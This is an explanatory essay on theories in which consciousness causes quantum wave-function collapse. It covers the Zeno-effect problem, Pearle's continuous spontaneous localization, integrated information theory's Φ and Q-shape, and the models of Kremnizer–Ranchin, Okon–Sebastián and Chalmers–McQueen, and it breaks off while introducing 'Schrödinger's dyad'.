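McQueen and Chalmers find the same obstacle when something outside a system disturbs it, so an alarm clock would not wake the sleeper. The clock's influence on the sleeper's brain also builds up continuously, so at first the two are in a superposition with a large amplitude for "the alarm has not yet affected the sleeper" and a tiny amplitude for "it has". If the law collapses this superposition at once, the sleeper will almost certainly remain unaffected, and the same thing will happen each time the influence starts to build up again.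 Okon and Sebastián describe a related conflict. Anything that cannot be superposed cannot become entangled either, so an electron's superposition could never reach the observer whose consciousness is supposed to collapse it.

This reasoning is consistent with the fact that a person can watch a moving car without stopping it. Ordinary watching measures the car's position only loosely, so the position is still free to be in very small superpositions, and according to Chalmers and McQueen that is all the car needs in order to move. A law that forbids superpositions of consciousness without exception leaves no such freedom, so the car example does not help to defend it.

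The same trouble arises for any theory on which measurement causes collapse, whatever measurement is. Chalmers and McQueen ask whether an electron can be in a superposition of being measured and not being measured. If it can, the textbook rule doesn't determine whether a collapse happens. If it can't, measurements never begin. They set the problem out as four claims that cannot all be true:

1. Whether a system is being measured is an observable.
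2. This observable never enters a superposition.
3. It changes, since measurements start and stop.
4. An observable that never enters a superposition never changes.

It is hard to deny that measurements start and stop. A new law would be needed for a device to jump directly from not measuring to measuring, without passing through a superposition of the two. If such superpositions were allowed and only a definite state of measuring triggered collapse, there would be little reason to expect definite results, because these superpositions usually evolve into further superpositions. Chalmers and McQueen conclude that the best option is to deny that measurement is an observable, and there are two serious ways to do so.

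One option is a strong form of dualism, on which a person's mind can be in a definite state while the brain is in a superposition. The property dualism described earlier is too weak, because it ties each experience to a brain state, which would freeze. The stronger dualism needs laws for how the mind changes independently of the brain, and nobody has supplied them. It may also only move the freezing elsewhere. If activity in the visual cortex causes a definite experience that instantly collapses the cortex, the cortex could freeze instead.

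The other way is to make the trigger a property of the wave function as a whole. The spread of a particle's position is one such property. It can change freely, but it has a definite value at every moment and is never in a superposition of two values. The size of a person's superposition of conscious states is a property of the same kind. Collapse could then depend on this size, with small superpositions surviving for a while and large ones collapsing quickly. On this version of the view, consciousness is only approximately resistant to superposition.

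### Collapse as a game of chance

The physicist Philip Pearle had already worked out how to make a collapse gradual. His theory, continuous spontaneous localization (CSL), is a spontaneous-collapse theory and gives minds no special role. Pearle compared it to a gambling game, which Chalmers and McQueen retell. One gambler has \$60 and another has \$40. They toss a fair coin repeatedly, and the loser of each toss pays the winner a dollar, until one of them has all \$100. Since the game is fair, the first gambler's average holding stays at \$60. At the end that gambler has either \$100 or nothing, so the average can only be \$60 if the chance of winning is 60%.

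In CSL the squared amplitudes of a superposition fluctuate like the gamblers' money, and the Born rule follows for the same reason. The electron with amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8 corresponds to stakes of \$36 and \$64. The odds depend only on the opening stakes, but the length of the game also depends on the size of the bets. With stakes of \$60 and \$40, a game lasts 2,400 tosses on average at a dollar a toss, but only 24 at ten dollars a toss.

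McQueen, Durham and Müller (2023), in *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model*, write the general equation for this kind of collapse in terms of a collapse operator $\hat{A}$, whose eigenstates the system collapses towards. If $\hat{D}_t$ is the difference between $\hat{A}$ and its average value in the state at time $t$, the equation is

$$d\psi_t = -i\hat{H}\psi_t\,dt + \sqrt{\omega}\,\hat{D}_t\psi_t\,dW_t - \frac{\omega}{2}\hat{D}_t^2\psi_t\,dt .$$

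The first term is ordinary Schrödinger evolution, generated by the Hamiltonian operator $\hat{H}$. $dW_t$ is random noise, which plays the role of the coin, and $\omega$ sets the overall speed. If the system is in an eigenstate of $\hat{A}$, $\hat{D}_t\psi_t$ is zero and only the Schrödinger term remains.

The gambling game can be recovered from the equation by leaving out the Schrödinger term and taking a superposition of two eigenstates with eigenvalues $a_1$ and $a_2$. If $p$ is the squared amplitude of the first, the equation gives

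$$dp = 2\sqrt{\omega}\,(a_1-a_2)\,p(1-p)\,dW_t .$$

The change in $p$ is noise with an average of zero, so the game is fair, and the factor $a_1-a_2$ is the size of the bet. Pearle's collapse operator is built from mass density, so a superposition of two very different arrangements of mass collapses quickly. A consciousness-collapse theory can use the same equation with an operator whose eigenstates match definite conscious states. The main proposals base this operator on integrated information theory, using either Φ or the "Q-shape", a mathematical description of which experience a system is having.

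Nobody can observe the noise, so predictions for experiments come from the density matrix averaged over every way the noise could go. The average obeys an equation of a type named after the physicist Göran Lindblad:

$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = -i[\hat{H},\rho] - \frac{\omega}{2}[\hat{A},[\hat{A},\rho]] .$$

Here $[X,Y]$ is short for $XY-YX$. In a table whose rows and columns are eigenstates of $\hat{A}$, the double bracket multiplies the entry in row $i$ and column $k$ by $(a_i-a_k)^2$. Without the Schrödinger term, therefore,

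$$\rho_{ik}(t) = \rho_{ik}(0)\,e^{-\frac{\omega}{2}(a_i-a_k)^2t} .$$

The diagonal entries, where $i=k$, stay constant, which preserves the Born-rule probabilities. The interference between states $i$ and $k$ decays at the rate $\frac{\omega}{2}(a_i-a_k)^2$, so it decays four times as fast when the eigenvalues differ by 4 as when they differ by 2. This happens for the same reason that a game with larger bets ends sooner.

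This has the form of the rule that Wigner leaned towards in his letter to Brandt, except that the rate now depends on how different the two states are. It also reconciles that letter with the 1961 essay, because the equation for a single run is non-linear, as Wigner had expected for conscious beings, while the equation for the average is linear. The restriction to this form is important because, as Chalmers and McQueen note, most non-linear changes to the Schrödinger equation would allow signals faster than light.

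### Would rapid collapse freeze the brain?

A finite rate of collapse does not stop change, but it can slow it down. Write $\Omega = \pi/2T$ for the frequency of the sleeper's flip, so that the probability of still being unconscious after a time $t$ without checks is $\cos^2\Omega t$. *Quantum Zeno dynamics* (2009) shows that after $N$ checks in time $t$ the probability is about $e^{-\Omega^2t^2/N}$. If the checks come at a rate $\Gamma = N/t$, this equals

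$$e^{-(\Omega^2/\Gamma)t} .$$

So when $\Gamma$ is much larger than $\Omega$, flips happen at a rate of about $\Omega^2/\Gamma$. (If the collapse is continuous and $\Gamma$ is the rate at which interference decays, the flip rate is twice this.) A change that would take a tenth of a second without collapses would take four seconds on average with a thousand evenly spaced collapses a second, and more than an hour with a million. Only an infinite collapse rate, which is what absolute resistance amounts to, would prevent the change altogether.

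An hour's delay would still be disastrous for a theory of human consciousness, so Chalmers and McQueen still treat the Zeno effect as a constraint. Superpositions must last long enough for experiences to change, but not so long that observations have no definite results. They leave open whether any choice of parameters in the equation meets both demands. Okon and Sebastián address the same worry about CSL and point out that the Schrödinger term and the collapse terms act together, so collapse is never the only process at work.

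Ordinary brain activity suggests that the danger is smaller than the calculation implies. Decoherence shrinks the off-diagonal entries in a neuron's density matrix just as a collapse would, and it should do so even faster than for the speck of dust described earlier, because a neuron is larger and sits in warm liquid. People can still think, so a rapid loss of interference must not be enough to freeze a neuron.

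Neurons keep working because they change state differently from the isolated two-state sleeper. A neuron fires when many ions cross its membrane, and each ion constantly collides with its surroundings. Over the timescales that matter to a neuron, the chance of a step forward is roughly proportional to the time elapsed, and frequent checking does not slow such changes. A consciousness-related collapse that acts on the same alternatives as the existing decoherence, and is slow compared with it, should add almost nothing.

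That seems a good answer to the Zeno worry for brains, but it works only if the definite conscious states match states that decoherence already keeps apart, such as different patterns of firing. A badly chosen collapse operator might not meet this condition. The answer doesn't protect a system that engineers have carefully isolated from its surroundings. If such a system were conscious, its collapses would show up as lost interference or slowed change, which is how experiments can put limits on the collapse rate. It also doesn't help if the resistance is absolute, because decoherence, though fast, has a finite rate.

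### What a superposed experience could be

If consciousness can change only by passing through superpositions, superpositions of conscious states exist. Chalmers and McQueen think most conscious beings may be in small superpositions most of the time. A superposition can be small because it is brief, because one of the experiences has a very low amplitude, or because the experiences are nearly alike. Chalmers and McQueen consider four accounts of what it would mean to be in such a state.

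Being in a superposition of experiences is different from having a familiar experience such as double vision, which is one definite experience. A person with double vision reports seeing an object at $a$ and at $b$. A person in a superposition of seeing it at $a$ and seeing it at $b$ would report just one place if making the report triggers a collapse. If it doesn't, there would be a superposition of two reports, each mentioning one place.

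There might temporarily be two subjects, each with one of the superposed experiences. Chalmers and McQueen set this aside as extravagant, since subjects would have to appear and disappear with every superposition and collapse.

A person might have the experience of $a$ and the experience of $b$ without having any experience that includes both. This would violate the principle, which Chalmers himself defended with Tim Bayne in 2003, that all of a person's experiences at one time belong to a single overall experience. Some philosophers think that patients with surgically disconnected brain hemispheres are exceptions, but their condition only distantly resembles a quantum superposition.

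Being in the superposition might be a new kind of experience that combines the experiences of $a$ and $b$, perhaps weighted by their amplitudes. Nobody would recognise the feeling, because attending to it or reporting it would tend to end it. Chalmers and McQueen find this account the most promising, and they compare it to some philosophers' view that people experience more than they can attend to and report. On this account, conscious states would include superpositions of the physical correlate's states as well as its definite states.

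In *Consciousness and Quantum Theory*, the philosopher Barry Loewer maintains that a superposition of seeing a live cat and seeing a dead one has no determinate conscious content at all, not even a vague mixture of the two. He also argues that any adequate theory must leave observers with enough definite experiences to serve as evidence for it. A model in which large superpositions collapse quickly can meet that requirement, even if he is right that observers have no determinate conscious content in the brief intervals before collapse.

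Chalmers and McQueen consider the need for superposed experiences a significant drawback, and it is most serious for anyone persuaded by Wigner. Wigner thought the friend's consciousness must be special because a superposition of experiences was absurd. If a superposition lasting a millisecond is possible, it is hard to see why one lasting an hour would be absurd. The remaining motivation is to give observations single results, which other collapse theories do without mentioning consciousness.

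Delaying the collapse may keep every experience definite. When the physical correlate enters a superposition, the person could immediately have just one of the corresponding experiences, chosen with the Born-rule probabilities, and the brain could collapse to match it a moment later. The delay would let the brain change, avoiding the Zeno effect. But the experience and the physical state would briefly not match, so the one-to-one correspondence between them would be lost, and nobody has worked out the idea in detail.

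### The first conscious being

Loewer considers the early universe a fatal problem for the consciousness-collapse view. There were no observers in the first few minutes. If a collapse requires a definite state of consciousness to exist already, then the universe evolves by the Schrödinger equation alone, which is very unlikely ever to produce such a state. It produces a superposition of histories with and without conscious beings, so a collapse would already be needed to produce the definite observer that the first collapse requires.

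If any superposition of consciousness and its absence instead triggered a collapse, Loewer argues, collapses would begin much too early. The state of the early universe probably had some tiny amplitude for conscious beings, and perhaps even empty space does. Frequent collapses would tend to localise particles and heat them up, which conflicts with what cosmologists know about that period.

If consciousness resists superposition absolutely, so that it can never be in one, there is no good explanation of how it first arose. Chalmers and McQueen can say that the conditions for consciousness were not met early on, and that nearly all the early collapses would have produced a state without consciousness. But with absolute resistance every later collapse has the same result, because the amplitude for consciousness can never grow.

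Consciousness could still arise if it resisted superposition only approximately. For a very long time, the universe is in a superposition, with no consciousness and no collapses. Eventually a physical correlate of consciousness develops in some part of the wave function, with a low amplitude. The superposition most likely collapses back to unconsciousness, but each time this happens there is some chance of a collapse to consciousness instead. If that chance were one in a million each time, the probability of ten million collapses in a row all leading back to unconsciousness would be about 1 in 22,000. A collapse to consciousness would also make definite whatever part of the planet's history was entangled with the organism.

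The gambling equation also helps answer Loewer's objection that collapses would happen too early and too often. The size of each random change is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is tiny when $p$, the squared amplitude for consciousness, is tiny. A collapse that removes a millionth of the wave function leaves the rest almost unchanged and should cause very little heating. The objection therefore rules out the absolute version but seems answerable for the approximate one, although the collapse rate must again be low enough for the amplitude to grow between collapses.

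### Relativity and tails

Chalmers and McQueen set aside two further problems because every theory of real collapse has them, whether the trigger is a mind or a mass. One arises when two entangled particles are far apart. Observing one collapses the state of both at once, but according to relativity, observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. A law of collapse therefore seems to need a preferred standard of simultaneity that relativity does not provide.

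The tails problem arises from the factor $p(1-p)$. As the squared amplitude $p$ of one component approaches 1, its random changes shrink, so the other component keeps getting smaller but never quite disappears. Someone who has looked at the detector and seen $a$ might be left with a squared amplitude of 0.999999 for that experience and 0.000001 for the experience of seeing $b$. Critics of collapse theories ask why the small component, which has all the structure of a person seeing $b$, does not count as a person seeing $b$. In Pearle's theory the small component is an alternative arrangement of matter, but in a consciousness-collapse theory it is an alternative experience, so the superposed experiences that were supposed to be brief would never entirely go away.

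## Models in which the amount of consciousness drives collapse

Pearle's equation for gradual collapse lets a theorist choose the collapse operator $\hat{A}$, which determines what becomes definite, and $\omega$, which sets the speed. In *Integrated Information-induced quantum collapse* (first appeared in 2015), Kremnizer and Ranchin (2018) make the speed depend on how much consciousness a system has. Okon and Sebastián use the amount of consciousness as the operator. Both pairs measure the amount with ideas from integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004.

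### How IIT measures consciousness

IIT treats a system as a network of units. Each unit has a few possible states, such as on and off, and the units update in steps. The network's transition probabilities give the chance that each possible current state leads to each possible next state.

The simplest example is the feedback dyad, two units A and B that swap their states at every step. Suppose A is on and B is off. A's being on has an effect, because it makes B certain to be on at the next step, and a cause, because B must have been on at the previous step. Without knowing A's state, one would give B a 50% chance of being on at each of those steps, so A raises both probabilities from 50% to 100%. B does the same for A, making it certain that A will be off.

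To find out whether the dyad is more than two separate units, one imagines cutting a connection and feeding the receiving unit random noise instead. $\Phi$ measures how much the least damaging cut changes the network's causes and effects. Chalmers and McQueen work it out for the dyad in the 2014 version of the theory. Each unit has a weight of 0.5, for the difference it makes to the other. Cutting either connection wipes out both units' contributions, shifting the probabilities by 0.5 for the future and 0.5 for the past, so

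$$\Phi = 0.5\,(0.5+0.5) + 0.5\,(0.5+0.5) = 1 .$$

If the units did not influence each other, no cut would change anything and $\Phi$ would be zero. A high $\Phi$ requires both mutual influence and many possible states. A camera with a million light sensors has a vast number of possible states, but each sensor works alone. Kremnizer and Ranchin contrast it with a million Christmas lights on one switch, which act together but have only two possible states.

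Any part of a brain is also a network, and so is a brain together with the notebook its owner is writing in. IIT avoids many overlapping minds by a rule that a system is conscious only if its value is higher than that of every system that shares units with it. In the current version of the theory, as Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) explain in *Integrated information theory*, $\varphi_s$ determines which systems are conscious, and $\Phi$ gives the quantity of consciousness in each. What counts as a unit (an atom, a neuron or a group of neurons) and how long a step lasts are also chosen to give the highest values.

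The units are physical parts, and the program a machine runs does not enter the calculation. Two machines can compute the same outputs with very different wiring. If signals in the first only travel forward, its $\Phi$ is typically zero, while the second may have feedback loops and a high $\Phi$. According to IIT, the second could then be conscious and the first not. Barrett and colleagues stress that the theory does not treat consciousness itself as a computation, even though researchers use an algorithm to calculate $\Phi$.

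### Where IIT stands

IIT suits collapse theorists because it is mathematically explicit and meant to apply to any physical system, not just brains. Most theories of consciousness don't provide a quantity that could go into an equation. Neither proposal depends on IIT being right, since Okon and Sebastián use it as an illustration and Kremnizer and Ranchin would accept a better measure.

The best-known evidence comes from experiments in which researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record its electrical response. The response is varied and spreads widely in people who are awake, but is more uniform and stays local in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. Barrett and colleagues find this encouraging for IIT but arguably just as compatible with rival theories. One of these is global neuronal workspace theory, on which a system is conscious of the information it broadcasts throughout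 the brain.

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the two theories against predictions that supporters of both had agreed on in advance. The researchers used scanners or implanted electrodes to record the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. The researchers could decode the kind of image from activity at the back of the brain for about as long as the image was visible, as IIT predicts. Adding data from the prefrontal cortex, at the front, did not improve the decoding. But IIT also predicts that areas at the back stay synchronised throughout an experience, and the researchers found only brief synchronisation. The workspace theory did no better, because the burst of prefrontal activity it predicts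 when an image disappears was generally missing. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes further tests in monkeys and mice.

These results matter less to a collapse theorist than they might seem to, because the collapse models use only a theory's mathematics. Ferrante and colleagues tested claims about which brain areas are involved in consciousness, and they acknowledge that the mathematical core of either theory is hard to test directly.

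In September 2023, a group of researchers posted a letter that called IIT pseudoscience. *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (IIT Concerned, Klincewicz and colleagues, 2025) argues that the theory's core claims are untestable even in principle. Tononi and his colleagues replied that the letter "had much fervor and little fact", as The New York Times (2025) reported. One of the named critics is Miguel Ángel Sebastián, who co-authored the model that uses $\Phi$ as its collapse operator. This is consistent, since the model does not require IIT to be true. Adding a collapse law also weakens the charge of untestability, because $\Phi$ would then affect interference, but a failed test would not show whether IIT or the collapse law was wrong.

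A more serious difficulty for the models is that nobody knows how to calculate $\Phi$ for a real object. IIT needs the probability of each next state given the present state alone. A neuron's present state often isn't enough to determine this, because its chance of firing also depends on when it last fired. IIT requires comparing every way of dividing a system into units and time steps, and Barrett and colleagues point out that if even one of the resulting descriptions has this kind of memory, the calculation has no unique answer. Continuous quantities such as voltage cause a similar problem, because IIT starts by treating all states as equally likely, which is impossible for a quantity without fixed limits.

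Researchers have therefore calculated $\Phi$ only for small imaginary networks. Barrett and colleagues argue that the measurements made on brains are proxies rather than approximations, because nobody can say how far they are from the true value. To apply a law of collapse, a physicist needs a value for every system at every moment, so both models are only templates for a theory until someone finds a measure that works.

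### A collapse rate that depends on integration

Kremnizer and Ranchin replace $\Phi$ with a quantity of their own, quantum integrated information. They take the density matrix $\rho$ of a whole system and compare it with what one would get by describing the parts separately and putting the descriptions side by side. Their measure is

$$\Phi_Q(\rho) = \min_{\text{partitions}} S\left(\rho \,\|\, \rho_1\otimes\dots\otimes\rho_N\right), \qquad S(\sigma\|\tau) = \mathrm{Tr}(\sigma\log\sigma) - \mathrm{Tr}(\sigma\log\tau).$$

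$S$ is the relative entropy, which measures how different two density matrices are. $\Phi_Q$ is zero for the electron and its detector before they interact. Afterwards they are entangled with amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8, and $\Phi_Q$ is about 1.89 bits. For three particles in an equal superposition of "all 0" and "all 1", separating one particle from the other two gives 2 bits and separating all three gives 3 bits, so $\Phi_Q$ is the smaller value, 2 bits.

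(The minimum has to range over divisions between given particles, as it does in this example. If it covered every mathematical way of splitting up the space of states, as the written definition allows, some split would make any entangled wave function look unentangled, and $\Phi_Q$ would be zero for all of them.)

In its simplest form, with one position operator $\hat{x}$, their equation is

$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = -i[\hat{H},\rho] - \frac{h(\Phi_Q)}{2}[\hat{x},[\hat{x},\rho]] .$$

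This is the averaged collapse equation from before, with position as the collapse operator and a collapse speed $h(\Phi_Q)$ that depends on $\Phi_Q$. The function $h$ is zero when $\Phi_Q$ is zero, so an unintegrated system obeys the Schrödinger equation however large it is. Kremnizer and Ranchin leave the rest of $h$ for experiments to determine, and suggest comparing objects of similar size but very different $\Phi_Q$.

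It is doubtful that $\Phi_Q$ measures consciousness, even if IIT is right. $\Phi_Q$ depends only on the state at one instant, whereas $\Phi$ depends on how the units affect one another over time. Two entangled particles that no longer interact can have a $\Phi_Q$ of 2 bits, but IIT would give them a $\Phi$ of zero. A feedback dyad with one unit definitely on and the other definitely off has a $\Phi_Q$ of zero and a $\Phi$ of 1. Kremnizer and Ranchin accept that complex lifeless objects might have a high $\Phi_Q$ and act as observers. They consider the model worthwhile even if $\Phi_Q$ has nothing to do with consciousness.

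Okon and Sebastián reject the model because its collapse rate is undefined unless $\Phi$ always has a definite value, and no ordinary quantum property always has one. This would be a good objection if the model used IIT's $\Phi$. But the model uses $\Phi_Q$, a property of the whole wave function that, like the spread of a particle's position, has a definite value in every state.

The variable speed could also allow signals faster than light. Pearle's theory prevents such signals because its equation for the average is linear. Here the speed depends on $\rho$ itself, so the equation is not linear. Kremnizer and Ranchin require that there be no such signals and hold that equations of this general form can meet this requirement, but they do not show it for a particular $h$.

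### Collapse onto a definite amount of consciousness

Okon and Sebastián replace Pearle's collapse operator with $\hat{\Phi}$, an operator whose eigenvalues are the possible values of $\Phi$. The interference between two states then decays at the rate

$$\frac{\omega}{2}\left(\Phi_1-\Phi_2\right)^2 .$$

A superposition of being wide awake and being in dreamless sleep would collapse quickly, because the two values are far apart.

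Okon and Sebastián argue that $\hat{\Phi}$ must exist, since in quantum mechanics every well-defined property of a system has an operator, but they do not write it down. Barrett and colleagues dispute that $\Phi$ is well defined. *The Subjective-Objective Collapse Model* (Okon and Sebastián, 2022) offers a construction that does not depend on IIT. One lists every conscious physical state, whether in neurons or silicon, and forms an operator that has all of them as eigenstates. This is meant to answer the worry that consciousness, like being a table, can take too many physical forms to correspond to a single operator.

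The construction requires the listed states to be orthogonal, and Okon and Sebastián say that they are because they are microscopically distinguishable. Distinguishability in this sense does not establish orthogonality, since two brain states that differ only by a tiny shift in one ion's position overlap almost completely. The construction also leaves open which eigenvalue belongs to each state.

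The speed of collapse is another problem. In the simplest spontaneous-collapse theory, a single particle collapses about once in 300 million years, but an object with $10^{23}$ particles collapses about ten million times a second. Such theories therefore keep chairs in one place while barely affecting atoms. $\Phi$ is not a sum over particles, so large systems would not automatically collapse faster. Okon and Sebastián propose making the collapse rate depend on the number of particles, or including that number in the operator. Either might work, but size would then account for part of what consciousness was supposed to explain.

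Using $\Phi$ also exposes these models to one of IIT's strangest results. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a simple grid of logic gates can have an arbitrarily high $\Phi$ if it is large enough, even when every gate is idle. Barrett and colleagues defend IIT by arguing that such a grid would have only an empty, unchanging experience, so a high $\Phi$ need not mean a rich mind. That defence does not help a model in which the value of $\Phi$ itself drives collapse. A superposition of a huge idle grid and the same gates disconnected would collapse extremely fast, even if the grid's experience were empty.

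### Why nobody sees a superposition

The operator $\hat{\Phi}$ breaks up superpositions of different perceptions, but a single definite experience of a detector in two states is stable if that experience is an eigenstate of $\hat{\Phi}$. Pearle's own theory avoids this problem because the detector's state collapses before anyone looks.

Why a person never has this experience depends on how the brain responds. Suppose that a brain in the ready state $|R\rangle$ comes to see $a$ when the reading is $a$, and $b$ when it is $b$. By linearity, a superposed detector then produces a superposition of perceptions, which collapses. But the laws of physics also allow a brain with a different ready state $|R^*\rangle$, which responds to the superposed detector with a single definite experience $|P_S\rangle$:

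$$|R^*\rangle\left(\alpha|a\rangle|D_a\rangle+\beta|b\rangle|D_b\rangle\right) \rightarrow |P_S\rangle\left(\alpha|a\rangle|D_a\rangle+\beta|b\rangle|D_b\rangle\right).$$

Okon and Sebastián argue that evolution would favour a brain that always responds in the same way. An animal with both ready states could enter a superposition of them, and collapse would pick one at random, so the animal would have no control over what its senses detected. An animal with two separate modules, one for each kind of response, would try to measure two incompatible properties at once, like a particle's spin in two directions, and would get reliable information about neither.

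The argument gives a reason for a brain to keep to one set of alternatives, but not for those alternatives to be definite places. Okon and Sebastián call the role of places a contingent fact about humans and accept that creatures that perceive superpositions are possible. Decoherence could explain why places are favored. The phase relation between two readings of a detector leaks into the surrounding air almost at once, so an animal that tracked superpositions of readings would find nothing stable to track, whereas places remain stable long enough to be worth knowing about.

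### The green and blue screens

Chalmers and McQueen considered the idea that $\Phi$ resists superposition, but rejected it. They imagine a person in a dark, isolated room, looking at a screen that can be green or blue. If the screen is in a superposition of the two colours, the person enters a superposition of seeing green and seeing blue. There seems to be no reason why one colour would make the person more conscious than the other. If $\Phi$ is the same for both experiences, the collapse rate is zero and the person stays in the superposition. Chalmers and McQueen think this happens because $\Phi$ measures only how conscious someone is, and many different experiences can share the same value.

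Okon and Sebastián reply that the values will almost never be equal. Different results affect the surroundings in many different ways, and the surroundings affect the observer, so the observer's $\Phi$ will differ too. Chalmers and McQueen answer that the dark room excludes this, because only the colour reaches the person's experience. Kent (2020), in *Collapse and Measures of Consciousness*, agrees with them and adds that an experimenter could send the coloured light straight to the eye without amplifying it. An artificial observer could also have circuits that respond only to the colour. Okon and Sebastián's reply from decoherence therefore applies to ordinary measurements, but not to the case Chalmers and McQueen describe.

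Kent's better reply is that green and blue light are very unlikely to excite exactly the same number of cells in the eye, or to send signals along matching paths. Each colour also triggers its own memories and associations, even if the person is not aware of them. $\Phi$ depends on all these details, so its values for green and blue should differ and keep changing.

The values of $\Phi$ could still be close. Kent points out that in theories of gravitational collapse, tiny differences between gravitational fields are supposed to cause very rapid collapse, and differences in $\Phi$ might do the same. Suppose that seeing green and seeing blue differ in $\Phi$ by a thousandth of the difference between waking and dreamless sleep. If the superposition of colours has to collapse in a hundredth of a second, the formula for the rate implies that the superposition of waking and sleeping must collapse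 a million times faster, in ten billionths of a second. Such rapid collapse need not freeze a brain, where decoherence is faster still, but it would be conspicuous in a well-isolated machine with a comparable difference in $\Phi$.

One might also try to make the values equal by adjusting the brightness of the green screen. Kent replies that knowing the right setting would require a neuron-by-neuron model of the person's brain, and that the match would not last.

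However, random variation supports Kent's case less than he suggests. The collapse equation acts on the brain like an outside meter that measures only $\Phi$. It can separate seeing green from seeing blue only to the extent that the readings would reveal the colour. If consciousness alone causes collapse, much of the noise in the brain is part of the superposition, so seeing green and seeing blue each go with a range of values of $\Phi$. If the two ranges were the same and $\Phi$ fluctuated in the same way in both cases, the collapse would select some pattern of fluctuation without favouring either colour.

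Kent therefore needs the systematic differences, such as those due to associations, to be large enough for the meter to tell the colours apart quickly. If the average values for green and blue differed by a tenth of the typical fluctuation, and $\Phi$ took a new random value every hundredth of a second, the meter would need about a hundred readings to begin to tell them apart. That would take a second, much longer than people take to recognise a colour. Nobody knows the real numbers. So the green and blue screens do not refute the model, contrary to what Chalmers and McQueen thought, but Kent has not shown that the model gives people definite experiences quickly enough.

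### Machines that match exactly

Two brain states probably don't have exactly the same $\Phi$, but engineers can build a machine with two states that do. Kent describes a network that sends a signal to one of two identical sub-networks, depending on whether its detectors receive blue or green light. $\Phi$ is the same in both cases, so a superposition of the two would last. But the two states also have the same structure, so according to IIT they have the same experience. The machine would be in a superposition of two physical states but not of two experiences.

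Kent thinks this undermines the intuition that seeing a green screen and seeing a blue one involve equal amounts of consciousness. That intuition assumes that one could swap the colours and leave everything else alone. But if the corresponding brain states were perfect mirror images, nothing in their structure could make one of them an experience of green and the other an experience of blue. Similarly, he argues, a creature with a perfectly symmetrical nervous system could turn towards a sound on its left or its right but would feel no difference between them. Experiences that differ need physical states that differ in structure, and such states will usually differ in $\Phi$.

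Different experiences usually, but not always, have different amounts of consciousness. The feedback dyad has a $\Phi$ of 1 both when only one unit is on and when neither is. Chalmers and McQueen calculate that these states have different structures in IIT and so count as different experiences. In Okon and Sebastián's model, a superposition of them would never collapse, because their $\Phi$ is equal. Kent accepts that such cases are possible and denies that they are absurd. Perhaps a system in a lasting superposition of two experiences has no experience at all. People would never have noticed this happening to them, because the states in their own superpositions soon come to differ in $\Phi$, which causes collapse, and afterwards they would remember only one definite experience.

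That position is consistent, but it gives up much of the consciousness-collapse view's appeal. Wigner wanted to rule out superpositions like this one for conscious beings generally, and Kent's suggestion would let a machine lose consciousness just because someone showed it a superposed screen. It also means that a machine could be conscious in each of two states and still fail to collapse a superposition of them, if its designers had matched the values of $\Phi$. Kremnizer and Ranchin's model avoids this consequence because its collapse rate depends on how much integration is present, not on the difference between two amounts. It would collapse the superposition as long as the two states differed in the positions of their parts and $\Phi_Q$ was high enough.

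Chalmers and McQueen have another objection, which applies to both models and which Kent sets aside. The consciousness-collapse view was appealing partly because it gave experience a role in the physical world. If only the amount of consciousness affects collapse, then whether someone is seeing green, hearing music or feeling pain matters only through its effect on a single number. To give the experiences themselves a role, the collapse operator would have to distinguish between them, so Chalmers and McQueen turn from $\Phi$ to the Q-shape.

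## The Chalmers–McQueen model and its 2026 complication

McQueen and Chalmers set two conditions for any property proposed as a trigger for collapse. Experiments must not already have shown it in superposition, and it must vary with the results that people observe. Position fails the first condition because the two-slit experiment shows it in superposition. Φ may fail the second because seeing a green screen and seeing a blue one could involve the same amount of consciousness. The Q-shape is IIT's description of the experience itself, so if IIT is right, different experiences have different Q-shapes. Chalmers and McQueen's 2021 model uses the Q-shape, so a superposition of two different experiences tends to collapse even if both involve the same amount of consciousness.

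### The Q-shape of the feedback dyad

A subsystem is any non-empty set of a system's units, so a system of $n$ units has $2^n-1$ subsystems. For each one, the Q-shape contains two probability distributions and a weight, written $\varphi$ ("small phi"). One distribution covers the whole system's possible next states and the other its possible previous states, given only the subsystem's present state. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, which set out the 2014 version of the theory (IIT 3.0), defines $\varphi$ as the distance between a subsystem's distributions and those that remain after the least damaging cut.

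The feedback dyad has three subsystems: A, B, and the pair AB. Its four states, in order, are 00, 01, 10, and 11, where 10 means that A is on and B is off. The calculation for state 10 follows.

1. A is on, so B will be on at the next step. A's own next state depends on B, whose present state counts as unknown here. The dyad will therefore be in 01 or 11, with probability ½ each, and the distribution is (0, ½, 0, ½).
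2. B must also have been on at the previous step, so A's distribution for the past is the same.
3. B is off, so A will be off and was off before. Both of B's distributions are (½, ½, 0, 0).
4. A and B each have a weight of 0.5, as in the earlier calculation of Φ.
5. The pair AB makes the next state certain to be 01, but A and B already achieve this separately. AB has a weight of zero and drops out.

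If A is off instead, B will be off at the next step, so A's distributions change to (½, 0, ½, 0). Nothing else changes. The full results are:

| State | A's two distributions | B's two distributions | Weight of A and of B | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | (½, 0, ½, 0) | (½, ½, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |
| 01 | (½, 0, ½, 0) | (0, 0, ½, ½) | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | (0, ½, 0, ½) | (½, ½, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |
| 11 | (0, ½, 0, ½) | (0, 0, ½, ½) | 0.5 | 1 |

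All four states have the same Φ, and no two have the same Q-shape. (A value of 2 for Φ also appears in the literature. McQueen and Tsuchiya (2023), in *When do parts form wholes?*, explain that the dyad has a Φ of 2 in the older IIT 2.0, which counts bits. The present state narrows four possible next states down to one, which is worth two bits, and neither unit alone carries any information about its own next state. In IIT 3.0 the value is 1.)

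### Schrödinger's dyad

Erwin Schrödinger imagined a cat in a superposition of being alive and being dead. Chalmers and McQueen accordingly give the name "Schrödinger's dyad" to a dyad in a superposition of 10 and 00. It is easy to describe how one would arise. Start with A off and B in an equal superposition of off and on, and let the units swap once:

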